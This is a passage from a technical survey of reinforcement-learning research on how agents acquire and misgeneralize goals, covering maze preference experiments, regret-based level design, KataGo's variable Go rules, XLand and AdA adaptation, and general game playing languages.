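Training had not determined what the agents should do with most of these pairs, so their choices could have been inconsistent. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent. The model predicts the chance that the agent chooses object A over object B from the difference between their scores:

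P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. No set of scores could correctly predict every choice of an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

The scores also showed that shape generally mattered more than colour, with some exceptions. For example, the agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest. Black may have been less useful for finding the goal because the maze walls were also black.

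This general pattern is the opposite of the colour preference that Langosco and colleagues found. Brown and Young attribute the pattern to convolutional networks' known tendency to rely on shape. But they trained each agent with only one random seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed alone can change an agent's preference. The averages over many agents are therefore more reliable than any single agent's result.

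An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. The second stage neither rewarded nor penalized this preference, because its mazes contained no blue objects or diamonds. An agent can therefore learn its new task well while keeping an old goal that doesn't show in the new training environment.

When two successive goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than one trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of training could therefore change the agent's final preferences considerably. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the two goals shared no features.

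### How latent policy gradients work

Brown and Young then tried to predict each agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, w, and trains these as if they were the whole policy.

The method describes an object by a list φ, which marks its colour and shape among the ten possible features. It then calculates the object's value as

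v = φ·Sw

The table of numbers S determines how quickly the agent learns to value each feature, and whether learning about one feature affects another. If the goal is the only object in the maze, the predicted chance that the agent reaches it is

P = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ)

The method simulates training by adjusting w in 100 small steps, each of which increases

J = P + τh(P)

The first term is the chance of success. The second contains the entropy h(P) = −P log P − (1 − P) log(1 − P), which is greatest when success and failure are equally likely. It stops P from rising all the way to 1, and τ sets how strongly it does so. The slope of J with respect to w is

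(1 − τv) P(1 − P) Sᵀφ

The slope reaches zero when v = 1/τ, so learning stops there. Brown and Young's fitted value of τ was 0.698, which gives v = 1.43 and a predicted success rate of about 81%. For a second stage of training, the method starts with w from the end of the first stage and repeats the process with the new goal. If the maze contains an unrewarded object, the calculation includes the chance of reaching that object, and training lowers the value of its features.

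A simplified calculation shows why the order matters. Brown and Young's fitted learning strengths, which come from SSᵀ, are 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 8.9 for crosses. If all values start at zero and learning about one feature doesn't affect another, training on a red diamond raises the values of red and diamond in the ratio 4.5 to 3.5 until they add up to 1.43, with red at 0.81 and diamond at 0.63.

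If the goal changes to a red cross, red already supplies 0.81 of the required 1.43. The agent learns the remaining 0.63, split between red and cross in the ratio 4.5 to 8.9. Cross therefore ends up at 0.41, compared with 0.95 if the agent had trained on the red cross alone.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Red cross only | 0.48 | 0 | 0.95 |
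| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.02 | 0.41 | 0.95 |

Diamond keeps its value of 0.63 in the third row because nothing in the second stage lowers it. Brown and Young note that the Rescorla–Wagner model, a classic model of animal conditioning, predicts a similar effect called blocking. An animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a tone later added to the light.

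### How well the method predicts preferences

The full method has 57 adjustable settings: 55 entries in S, the value of τ and a common starting value for w. Brown and Young fitted these to the observed choices of all the agents together. They measured the error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and observed chances of reaching the first object, the second or neither.

| Prediction method | Error, fitted to all agents | Error on two-stage agents, fitted only to one-stage agents | Preferred object correct |
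|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 | 87.7% |
| Ignoring the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.202 | 87.1% |
| Using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 | 77.3% |
| Equal chance for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | n/a |

The last column again leaves out near-ties and uses the settings fitted to all agents. The method also worked on agents it had not been fitted to. When Brown and Young held out a quarter of the training histories at a time, the average error rose only to 0.153.

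Ignoring the first stage made the predictions much worse, which supports the finding that early goals persist. When the method was fitted to all agents, ignoring the order of the stages barely reduced accuracy, so the strong order effects in some pairs account for little of the overall variation.

When Brown and Young removed the episodes in which the agent reached neither object, the method's predictions were weaker, and it identified the preferred object in 79.0% of pairs. Part of its success therefore came from predicting how often agents would reach either object.

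Even a model that fitted a separate value for every feature to each agent's observed choices had an error of 0.125. Latent policy gradients came fairly close to that limit, with an error of 0.151, despite using the same 57 settings for every agent. Fitting a separate value for every object lowered the error to 0.092, so some preferences depended on particular combinations of colour and shape, which a model that simply adds a colour value and a shape value can't represent.

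Brown and Young tested only small mazes, one network design, one learning algorithm and at most two stages of training. They hope to extend the method to language models trained in several stages, where there may be no short list of features to start from. The agents' moves and the maze walls also worked the same way throughout, so the experiments don't show whether preferences predicted this way would hold under new dynamics.

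## Choosing training levels by the agent's regret

The designers had to know in advance that the coin's position mattered in order to move it in some of CoinRun's training levels. Regret-based environment design aims to find useful levels without that knowledge. It uses a program, called an adversary, to pick training levels where the agent's regret is high. Regret is the gap between the agent's expected reward in a level and the best achievable there. Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced the method in 2020 to make agents more capable in unfamiliar levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied whether the method also stops agents from learning proxy goals.

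### Levels that distinguish two goals

In one environment used by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a mouse in a maze earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so going to that corner is a proxy goal. They call a level with the cheese in that corner non-distinguishing, because every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one. Training on such levels can never discourage an agent from pursuing the proxy.

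A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best policy's true reward by more than C. Most mazes with the cheese away from the corner qualify, since a mouse could satisfy the proxy goal by going to the corner and staying there, without getting the cheese. A maze whose walls cut off the cheese doesn't qualify, because no policy can earn any true reward in it.

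Goal misgeneralization is a particular risk when only a small share α of training levels distinguish the goals but a large share β of deployment levels do.

### What each objective guarantees

Standard training aims for the highest average reward over a fixed distribution of levels. Let G(π; Λ) be the regret of policy π averaged over a distribution Λ, with total rewards between 0 and 1. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider every policy within ε of the best average. They prove that if α ≤ ε, at least one of these policies is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and satisfies

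G(π; Λtrain) ≤ ε and G(π; Λdeploy) > βC

The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy in every level, and whose loss exceeds C wherever that is possible. In training, its loss is zero in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. In deployment, its loss exceeds C in a share β of the levels.

Suppose that 1% of training levels distinguish the goals and that training stops once the policy's average return is within 0.02 of the best possible. The proxy policy loses at most 0.01 on average, so training can stop with this policy. If 90% of deployment levels distinguish the goals, and the policy loses more than 0.5 in each of them, its average loss in deployment is more than 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

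The alternative objective is to minimize regret on the worst distribution of levels that an adversary can choose. If a policy comes within ε of the smallest achievable worst-case regret, its regret in deployment is at most ε, whatever mix of the same levels it meets there:

G(π; Λdeploy) ≤ maxΛ G(π; Λ) ≤ 0 + ε

The first inequality holds because the adversary could have chosen the deployment levels. The second holds because the policy can observe which level it is in, so a single policy can act optimally in every level and the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero.

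In the example, the adversary can choose levels exclusively from the 1% that distinguish the goals. On those levels, the proxy policy's regret is above 0.5, far more than the permitted 0.02. Any policy that stayed within that limit would lose at most 0.02 in deployment.

This guarantee is stronger because training has to meet a stricter standard. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within ε of the best on every possible mix of levels must meet the worst-case standard. The theorem is therefore close to a restatement of what robustness means, and whether training can find such a policy is a question for experiments. If the adversary falls short of the highest regret by δ, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + δ.

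### When the agent can't see the rule

The guarantee also weakens if the agent can't tell levels apart. Suppose the bridge from the earlier example is sound in one level and broken in another, and the two levels look identical from the fork. The bridge is worth 0.9 if sound and 0 if broken, while the road is always worth 0.729. An agent that takes the bridge with probability p has a regret of 0.171(1 − p) if the bridge is sound and 0.729p if it is broken. The larger of the two regrets is smallest at p = 0.19, where both are about 0.139, and more training can't reduce it further.

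The adversary then has no reason to pick a level where an avoidable mistake by the agent lowers its return by only 0.1. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) showed in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that learning can stagnate in this way. Their algorithm, ReMiDi, keeps improving the agent on other levels after worst-case regret cannot be reduced further.

### Domain randomization against an adversary

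Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both objectives in three kinds of maze on a 13×13 grid. Their baseline was domain randomization, which draws new levels at random from a fixed distribution. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with further runs at 0% and 100%, and then tested the agents on both kinds of level. The last column of the table gives the share of distinguishing levels that domain randomization needed for its agents to do well in them.

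| Environment | Common training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share domain randomization needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, agents trained with domain randomization still did well in the common levels. In the distinguishing levels they went to the corner, collected the dish or gathered too many keys, so their low scores came from pursuing the proxy rather than from incompetence.

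Each regret-based agent trained with one of two adversaries. Prioritized level replay (PLR) samples random levels, stores the 4,096 with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on those. ACCEL also makes small random edits to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting position. In the main experiments, these edits could create more distinguishing levels from existing ones but could not turn a common level into a distinguishing one.

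In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method produced agents that found the cheese when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while domain randomization needed 10%. ACCEL with exact regret calculations worked in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels, down to one in 100,000. PLR with estimated regret was the least reliable regret-based method overall.

Regret-based methods took about twice as long to run in the two cheese environments, but training domain randomization for longer did not close the gap. In Cheese on a Dish, domain randomization gradually overcame the proxy at a share of 0.1% when training continued past 200 million steps. At lower shares, it still performed worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

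The rare levels didn't have to show every possible cheese position. When the experimenters placed the cheese only within a limited region around the corner, regret-based agents sometimes still learned to find it anywhere in the maze, while domain randomization failed at every region size they tried. But when they tested otherwise successful agents with the cheese in 122 positions in the same maze, the agents did badly in some of those positions.

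The way a level is encoded in the network's input also affects the results. The dish normally appeared in six input channels and the cheese in one. With only one channel for the dish, even domain randomization was fairly robust at small shares. Extra channels made agents trained with domain randomization much more likely to pursue the dish, but had little effect on agents trained with the regret-based methods.

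### Why not train on the lowest rewards?

An adversary that picks levels only by how little reward the agent gets treats unsolved and unsolvable levels alike, although the agent can learn nothing from the unsolvable ones. For example, a mouse gets 0 both when it ignores reachable cheese and when walls make the cheese unreachable. If the best achievable reward is 0.9 in the first maze and 0 in the second, the mouse's regret is 0.9 in the first and 0 in the second.

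Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in Cheese in the Corner. For most training distributions, about 80% of the levels the adversary stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of randomly generated levels with the cheese in the corner. The agents did badly even in ordinary levels. In theory, too, an agent that pursues a proxy can satisfy this objective, because an agent that does as well as possible in the worst level has no incentive to do better elsewhere.

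*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) points out a different weakness of regret. It compares the agent with the best possible outcome, which doesn't show whether the agent did harm. Suppose the best outcome is worth 1 and the agent achieves 0.5. Its regret is 0.5 whether the outcome without it would have been 0.2, in which case it helped, or 0.8, in which case it did harm. A regret bound of 0.02 leaves little room for such harm on this scale, but the distinction matters when training can't reach a low regret.

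### Why training may stop at the proxy

The theorem about average reward shows that a proxy policy can pass, not that training will find one. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, offer a reason why it might. In an idealized Bayesian model of learning, they show that a simpler policy can win out over a better but more complex one until the learner has seen enough episodes. The switch comes at roughly the number n for which

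n / log n = (difference in complexity) / (difference in average regret)

Suppose that seeking the cheese is more complex than seeking the corner by 300 on the paper's complexity scale, and that it lowers average regret by 0.1. The switch from seeking the corner to seeking the cheese then comes after about 31,000 episodes. If the levels where seeking the cheese helps become ten times rarer, the reduction in regret falls to 0.01 and the switch comes after about 386,000 episodes. On this account, an adversary helps by making those levels common again.

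To test the general pattern, Elliott and colleagues trained agents on a grid without inner walls. They placed the cheese at random in 40% to 70% of levels and in the top-left corner in the rest. The agents first moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Many then went reliably to the corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way, before they learned to go straight to the cheese. In 25 agents trained with the cheese at random in 60% of levels, the average complexity estimate rose from 28 to 126 to 329 across these three stages. Stopping early would have left a policy that favoured the corner. It remains unknown how closely ordinary training follows the idealized model.

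### Estimating regret without knowing the best policy

An adversary that chooses levels by regret needs a measure of how well the agent could have done. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could calculate this exactly because their mazes were small. For Keys and Chests, their program compared 21,600 possible orders of collecting the objects. *TRACED* (2025) notes that the best policy is unknown in complex environments, so practical methods estimate regret.

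Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested an estimate of regret that subtracts the agent's recent average reward in a level from the highest reward it has ever earned there. This estimate is too low if the agent has never done well in the level. An agent that always gathers every key before opening the last chest may have taken the same detour in its best attempt, so its estimated regret is close to zero. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomization. The researchers suggest that ACCEL's ability to edit levels became a disadvantage because it amplified the effect of the biased estimates.

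*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in mazes with a key and a locked door. In most random mazes the agent can ignore both, but in a few the door blocks the only route to the goal. The paper's regret estimate uses the agent's value function. If the agent reaches a square that it values at 0.9 and then ends the episode with no reward, it could apparently have done much better. PLR did very poorly in these mazes with two older estimates and much better with the new one.

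Mead and colleagues also trained a program that builds each maze while the agent explores it. This worked better than replaying random levels, and its advantage increased as the training mazes grew from 13×13 to 17×17 and 21×21. However, training took about four times as long.

These experiments tested whether agents learned a skill, and the new regret estimate might still fail to detect a proxy goal. The CoinRun critic assigned high value to the end wall, and the coin had no effect on its value estimates, so a regret estimate based on it would show no loss when the agent ran past the coin. Mead and colleagues also give a score of zero to levels the agent has never solved, to exclude impossible ones. That would discard a solvable maze in which a corner-seeking mouse had never reached the cheese.

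Other methods choose levels by learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses this score, which is highest for levels the agent solves half the time. Learnability too is zero for a level the agent never solves, whether because it lacks skill or because it pursues the wrong goal.

### What the training levels must include

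Even a perfect estimate of regret helps only if the adversary can produce the right levels. When the training distribution contained no levels that distinguished the proxy goal from the intended one, the main version of ACCEL failed. A version whose edits could also move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests succeeded without such levels in the training distribution. The designers had to let the adversary vary the feature that exposed the proxy goal, though they didn't have to identify that goal.

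The reward function must also be correct in these rare levels. If it mistakenly rewarded the mouse for walking into a particular wall, a mouse that went to the cheese instead could have high measured regret. The adversary would then choose levels with that wall more often, and training on them would teach the mouse to exploit the mistake.

The formal setting lets the dynamics differ between levels, so a broken bridge could count as just another level, but the experiments make little use of this. A new wall changes where a step leads, much like the barrier in Tolman's detour task, but the agent can see the wall, and the reward function and the rules for moving, collecting keys and opening chests stay the same. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) extends environment design to pairs of tasks and levels, so the objective can vary too. The full guarantee would cover a new rule only if the adversary could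 use that rule in training and the agent could tell when it applied.

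## Training one network on many rule sets

KataGo, an open-source program for the board game Go, trains under varied rules and receives the current rules as input. DeepMind's XLand agents similarly train on varied goals and receive the current goal as input. Their successor, AdA, also has to discover hidden rules by trial and error.

### How KataGo varies the rules of Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround empty intersections and capture each other's stones. Black moves first, so White receives compensation points, called komi, typically 7.5. Rules differ between countries on scoring, repeated positions, and suicide, a move that removes the player's own stones.

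KataGo learns from self-play guided by tree search, as AlphaZero does. Developers of most similar Go programs had fixed the board size and the rules, but Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, drew them at random for each training game:

- **Board size:** 37.5% of games used the full 19×19 board, rising to 50% after two days of training. The rest ranged from 9×9 to 18×18, with larger boards more common.
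- **Komi:** The average was 7, with a standard deviation of 1. In 5% of games the standard deviation was 10, which gave the network experience with extreme values.
- **Repetition:** One rule forbids recreating any earlier board position. The other forbids it only if the same player would move next. Each applied in half of the games.
- **Suicide:** Half of the games allowed it.

This version used only area scoring, which gives a player one point for each of their stones on the board and each empty point they surround. A new training run, whose first networks came out in January 2020, added Japanese-style territory scoring. Territory scoring counts surrounded empty points and captured stones, but not the stones still standing on the board.

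People who use territory scoring usually agree at the end of the game on which stones are dead. A program playing itself needs rules that settle this through play, so KataGo's developers added two cleanup phases to the end of the game. In the second phase, every move earns a point, which offsets the point a player loses by filling in their own territory to capture dead stones.

The network receives the position as a set of grids and the rules as a short list of numbers, including the komi divided by 15, the repetition rule and whether suicide is legal. One layer turns this list into a set of offsets and adds them at every point on the board. The same stones therefore produce different activations under different rules, starting at the first layer.

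To train on several board sizes at once, KataGo pads smaller boards with blank space and resets that space to zero whenever a layer writes into it. Its developers report that, up to the level of human professionals, it learned no more slowly on mixed sizes than on 19×19 alone, and possibly faster.

### Predicting the score as well as the winner

AlphaZero's value function learns only from who won. KataGo also predicts the final score and which player will own each point on the board. Suppose Black finishes a 19×19 game with 184 points and White with 177. Black is 7 points ahead before komi, so Black wins by half a point if the komi is 6.5 and loses by half a point if it is 7.5. The winner changes, but the owner of every point stays the same, so a network that predicts ownership can reuse most of what it has learned.

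This works less well if the new komi changes how people should play, because a player who is now behind has to take risks. But the extra predictions also give the network more precise feedback. If it misjudged one corner, the ownership result shows which corner, and the fact that it lost the game would not.

When Wu removed the score and ownership predictions, the program needed about 1.65 times as much self-play computation to reach the same strength. He measured strength on the 19×19 board with a komi of 7.5, so the experiment shows that these predictions speed up learning, but it doesn't measure how much they help the network adjust to a new komi.

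### A win that becomes a loss under different scoring

*Perfect komi on 7x7 Go, Japanese rules*, a 2020 post by KataGo's developer, lightvector, reports a network's evaluation of an empty 7×7 board using about 200,000 search simulations. The table shows Black's estimated chance of winning.

| Komi | Area scoring | Territory scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | not given | 94% |
| 8.5 | 95% | 11% |
| 9.5 | 5% | not given |

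With a komi of 8.5, the same empty board is almost certainly a win for Black under area scoring and probably a loss under territory scoring. The estimates imply that, before komi, perfect play puts Black 9 points ahead under area scoring and 8 points ahead under territory scoring:

Area scoring: 9 − 8.5 = +0.5, so Black wins

Territory scoring: 8 − 8.5 = −0.5, so White wins

The scoring rule also changes which moves work. In one line of play, White plays inside Black's area to create threats. According to KataGo's analysis, Black can defeat this plan under area scoring, but under territory scoring White has an answer to Black's reply. Subtracting a point from every area-scoring evaluation would give the right winner on the empty board but would not find White's winning moves.

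Earlier analysts put the fair komi at 9 under both scoring systems. KataGo's later opening books give 9 for area scoring but 8 for territory scoring, though nobody has proved either figure. The percentages come from the network and the search together, so they don't show how well the network would adjust without search.

### Larger boards and corrected rules

The 2020 networks trained on boards from 7×7 to 19×19. KataGo's developers report that these networks played at a high level on boards with sides in the 20s and 30s without further training. In the release notes for *Bigger board sizes (just for fun)*, they add that play would probably be better on boards only slightly larger than 19×19, and that score estimates might become less accurate.

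KataGo's developers are less positive on the project's *Extra Networks* page, where they write that the official networks available in 2025 "start to behave nonsensically" on boards with sides in the 30s. A network that a volunteer had fine-tuned on large boards almost always beat them at those sizes. The two accounts may describe different networks, and neither includes a controlled comparison. Training on a single board size can also undo the benefits of training on many. Another network became one of the strongest on 9×9 boards after months of fine-tuning only on that size, but the developers warn that it will have lost its ability to evaluate positions on other sizes.

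Changing what a rule means causes a different problem. Around the start of 2021, the developers corrected their version of the Japanese rules, which had mishandled a position called double ko death. In a ko, the players could keep recapturing single stones forever. In double ko death, a group can't be saved because two kos are available at once. The developers warn that networks trained before the correction may misjudge such positions even in updated software.

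As in the broken bridge example, the update gives the tree search the correct rules but leaves the network's old values in place. The network's input presumably doesn't reflect the correction, because it identifies the scoring system but doesn't define it. Users therefore need a new network as well as the new program.

Another fine-tuned network shows that these inputs mean only what the network learned in training. It plays a variant in which Black tries to keep the whole board, normally in a modified program with a komi near 360. In the ordinary program, the right setting for this network is a komi of 20, because that produces the input number it learned for the variant.

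### Generated worlds and goals in XLand

KataGo always plays to win at Go, but the agents that Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* could receive a different goal in every task. Their environment, XLand, is a simulated 3D world that agents see in the first person. Each task combines a layout of floors, ramps and objects with a goal for each player and a choice of other players. The rules of movement and physics are the same in every task.

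A program generates goals from relations such as being near, on, holding or seeing something. A goal might be to either hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one or put a black pyramid on an orange floor. About 200 basic relations give more than 10¹⁸ possible goals with three options of three relations each. The agent earns a point for every step on which its goal is met, up to 900 points in a two-minute episode. It receives its goal as an input, but not its reward or the other players' goals.

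Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to learn from. Before using a task, the training program ran ten episodes with the agent and ten with a policy that acted at random. It kept the task if the agent rarely scored highly but reliably beat the random policy, and the random policy scored poorly. The thresholds changed during training, as the program copied and adjusted the settings of the more successful agents.

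Without this selection, the agents' score at the 10th percentile of test tasks fell by about 65%. But like selection by learnability, the method can drop tasks that would correct a wrong goal, because the agent gets no reward in them.

Stooke and colleagues tested their final agent on 1,678 new combinations of world and game, each with seven sets of other players, or 11,746 tasks in total. It scored at least one point in 95% of them, and the researchers judged the rest to be impossible even for people. Its median score was 112% of a reference score based on the best mixture of previously trained agents. That reference score did not represent perfect play, so a result above 100% doesn't mean the agent had mastered the tasks.

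The researchers also designed 42 tasks by hand, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. The agent averaged 585 points out of 900, but some of the tasks exposed what its training had left out:

- When a chasm separated it from its target, the agent fell in and couldn't get out. Training had never included places from which it couldn't escape.
- In one task, it managed to build a ramp from a loose object, but it failed when it needed several ramps.
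- When another player was following it, it failed to lead that player to the required floor.

After 100 million more training steps on each of a selection of these tasks, which took about 30 minutes, average scores rose from 39% to 77% of the maximum. Agents trained from scratch for the same time reached 9%. The fine-tuned agent also learned to lead the other player to the right floor in an easy version of that task.

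### Hidden rules in AdA

XLand's agents had trained on many goals but under only one set of physical rules. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) added rules for combining objects. One such rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come close together. The environment can show these rules to the agent, hide them completely, or hide only which objects or relations they involve.

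The agent, AdA, attempts each task several times. Each attempt, called a trial, lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world then returns to its starting state, but AdA keeps its memory. Training episodes contained up to six trials. AdA's inputs include its goal, its last action and reward, and any visible rules. Its network weights stay fixed during testing, so it can improve between trials only by using what it remembers.

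AdA's tasks came from a pool of 25 billion. The training program favoured tasks on which the agent still had high estimated regret in the last trial, after it had time to practise. This worked much better than choosing tasks at random, and better than a simpler filter that compared AdA with an agent that did nothing.

Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. Extra trials improved its score on more than 80% of them. With only one trial, it did as well as an agent trained only on single trials, so learning to adapt had not made its first attempts worse.

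In a task called Wrong Pair Disappears, AdA tried different combinations of objects and sometimes reached a dead end. After finding the right combination, it repeated that combination more efficiently in later trials. When given eight trials, its final score was close to that of an agent fine-tuned on the test tasks.

The researchers also compared AdA with people on 30 hand-designed tasks. AdA's scores improved at least as quickly as people's on most tasks, especially over the first few trials. The scores themselves are harder to compare because the human players reported lag.

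AdA failed at a task that people could solve by using one object as a tool to move another. This kind of tool use was extremely rare in training. AdA also stopped improving after 13 trials. When Bauer and colleagues trained it on episodes of up to 24 trials and gave it a longer memory, it continued to adapt for more than 30 minutes. So the ability to adapt also depends on the range of situations in training.

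### Being told a rule and discovering it

KataGo is given the komi before its first move, while AdA may need several trials to find out how objects combine. This difference matters in the broken bridge example, where the bridge is worth 0.9 if it is sound and 0 if it is broken, and the road is worth 0.729. An agent that is told the bridge's condition can always choose correctly, but one that isn't told and has only one trial should take the bridge only if the chance that it is sound is above 0.729 / 0.9, or 81%.

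With k trials and a memory, the agent can test the bridge first and then use the better route. If q is the chance that the bridge is sound, this strategy earns an expected total of

0.9kq + 0.729(k − 1)(1 − q)

Always taking the road earns 0.729k. Testing the bridge is therefore worthwhile when

q > 0.729 / (0.729 + 0.171k)

The threshold is 68% for two trials and 25% for 13. An agent should be willing to risk more to learn something when it will have more chances to use it.

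Testing is worth the risk here because each fall ends only one trial. If the environment never reset, a fall would end all future trials, and testing would be worthwhile only above the original 81%. XLand's agents faced a similar problem at the chasm, where a single mistake trapped them for the rest of the episode.

Telling a network the rules is faster than having it discover them, but this works only for rules that the input can express and the network has learned to use. KataGo has inputs for komi and suicide, but none for a new way of moving stones. AdA can try to discover a rule that nobody has described, provided it has learned which experiments to try. Demonstration falls between telling and discovery. When a fine-tuned agent chose AdA's actions in the first trial, AdA did better in later trials than it did without help, although it did not match the demonstration.

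Later work has studied discovery with less compute, and has sometimes hidden the goal as well. XLand-MiniGrid (2024) replaces the three-dimensional world with small grids and can run thousands of environments on one graphics processor. In the version that *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the agent receives neither the goal nor the rules and gets a reward only at the end of a successful episode. *ARM-FM* (2025) uses 1,000 XLand-MiniGrid tasks to test adaptation to unknown rules.

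*From Memories to Maps* (2025) examines what such agents learn to do with their memory. It reports that a transformer trained across many mazes often went straight to a reward after finding it once, and could discover shortcuts. It did better than standard reinforcement learning methods given the same experience. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains language models in the same way on games such as Minesweeper and Wordle, and tests them on others, including Mastermind and mazes.

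### Following a goal and having one

KataGo's evaluations change with the rules, which is consistent with a stable goal of winning under whatever rules apply. But part of this goal is in the search program, which scores finished games by the current rules. None of the rule sets in KataGo's training reverse the winning condition the way Misère Hex does, so its success is little evidence of how it would handle such a reversal.

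Even in ordinary Go, KataGo's objective combines winning with a small incentive to increase its score, which Wu added partly to make the program more useful for analysing people's games. For most of the 2019 training run, finishing 10 points above the expected score on a 19×19 board was worth about 0.12, while turning a loss into a win was worth 2.

In 500 tasks, Stooke and colleagues changed an XLand agent's goal partway through an episode. The agent then scored almost exactly as well as one whose memory they had erased at that moment, so pursuing the first goal did not interfere with the second. By contrast, the maze agents that Brown and Young trained on one object and then another often kept a preference for the first.

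The difference may be that the maze agents had no goal input, so training had to build each goal into their weights. XLand's agents learned to act on a goal description that could change from task to task. The way they use that description stays stable, but the tests covered only goals built from familiar relations, so an agent could follow all of those goals correctly and still misinterpret a new kind.

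AdA receives both a description of its goal and its past rewards, which normally match. Researchers could make them differ by telling it to stand near a purple cube but rewarding it for standing near a black one. If the agent moved to the black cube after a few trials instead of staying with the purple one, it would be following the reward rather than the description.

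## Programs that receive the rules when play begins

KataGo can adjust to a new komi because it trained on many komi values and takes komi as an input. General game playing is more demanding because a program receives the complete rules of a game that may be new to it, has a short time to prepare, and then must play without help from its developers. It has no stored evaluation of the game, so it has to work one out from the rules.

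### Rules written as logic

In 2005, the Stanford Logic Group launched a yearly competition for programs that receive the rules when play begins. Its games are written in the Game Description Language (GDL), which Banerjee and Stone's early value-transfer programs also read. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) describes a GDL game as a set of facts together with rules for deriving new facts.

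Consider a game in which Red and Blue take turns marking cells on a 2×2 board. Red wins by filling a column and Blue by filling a row. Part of its description could look like this:

```
(init (cell top left empty))
(init (turn red))

(<= (legal ?player (mark ?row ?col))
    (true (turn ?player))
    (true (cell ?row ?col empty)))

(<= (next (cell ?row ?col ?player))
    (does ?player (mark ?row ?col)))

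(<= red_column
    (true (cell top ?col red))
    (true (cell bottom ?col red)))

(<= (goal red 100) red_column)
(<= terminal red_column)
```

In each rule, the first expression holds if all the expressions after it hold. Words that begin with a question mark are variables, and a variable must stand for the same thing throughout a rule.

Suppose Red has marked the top left, Blue has marked the bottom right, and it is Red's turn. Under the rule for legal moves, only Red can move, and it can mark either the top right or the bottom left. If Red marks the bottom left, the "next" rule puts a red mark there. Red then has both cells of the left column, so Red scores 100 and the game ends.

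A full description also needs rules that alternate turns, cover Blue's wins and keep existing marks in place. In GDL, anything the rules don't derive is false, so a mark disappears after one move unless a rule preserves it.

Apart from a few reserved words such as "legal", "next" and "goal", the names in the rules have no meaning to the program. Replacing "red_column" with a random string throughout would leave the game unchanged.

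### Evaluations built from the rules

Barney Pell worked on a version of the problem in the early 1990s. His program Metagamer played symmetric chess-like games, which include chess and checkers. A second program generated new games of this kind at random, so nobody could tune Metagamer for them in advance. Metagamer evaluated positions by adding up the scores from several "advisors". Each advisor used the rules of the current game to measure something generally useful, such as mobility or progress towards promotion.

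A program can estimate piece values from the rules by counting the moves available to each piece. Averaged over all squares of an empty chessboard, a knight has 5.25 moves, a bishop 8.75 and a rook 14. These averages rank the pieces correctly, but they make a rook worth 2.7 knights, compared with 1.8 in AlphaZero's games. If pawns can also step sideways, a pawn that had one ordinary move can have up to three. The count therefore raises the pawn's value as soon as the rule changes, and AlphaZero's estimates for Pawn-sideways also give the pawn a higher value.

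Pell chose the advisors himself, with chess-like games in mind. GDL has no built-in terms for pieces or boards, so later programs had to look for useful quantities in the rules. James Clune's program, which won the 2005 competition, took its features from expressions in the game description. If a rule contains a term for red marks, for example, the number of red marks in a position is a candidate feature. Other candidates measured distances, or how much of a multi-part condition was already true.

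Many of these candidate features are useless, so Clune's program tested how stable each one was. It compared how much a feature varied across positions from random play with how much it varied from one position to the next. The balance of material is a better feature than whose turn it is, because it differs between games but usually changes slowly within one, while the turn changes with every move. The program used stable features to estimate the final score, each side's freedom to move and how close the game was to ending.

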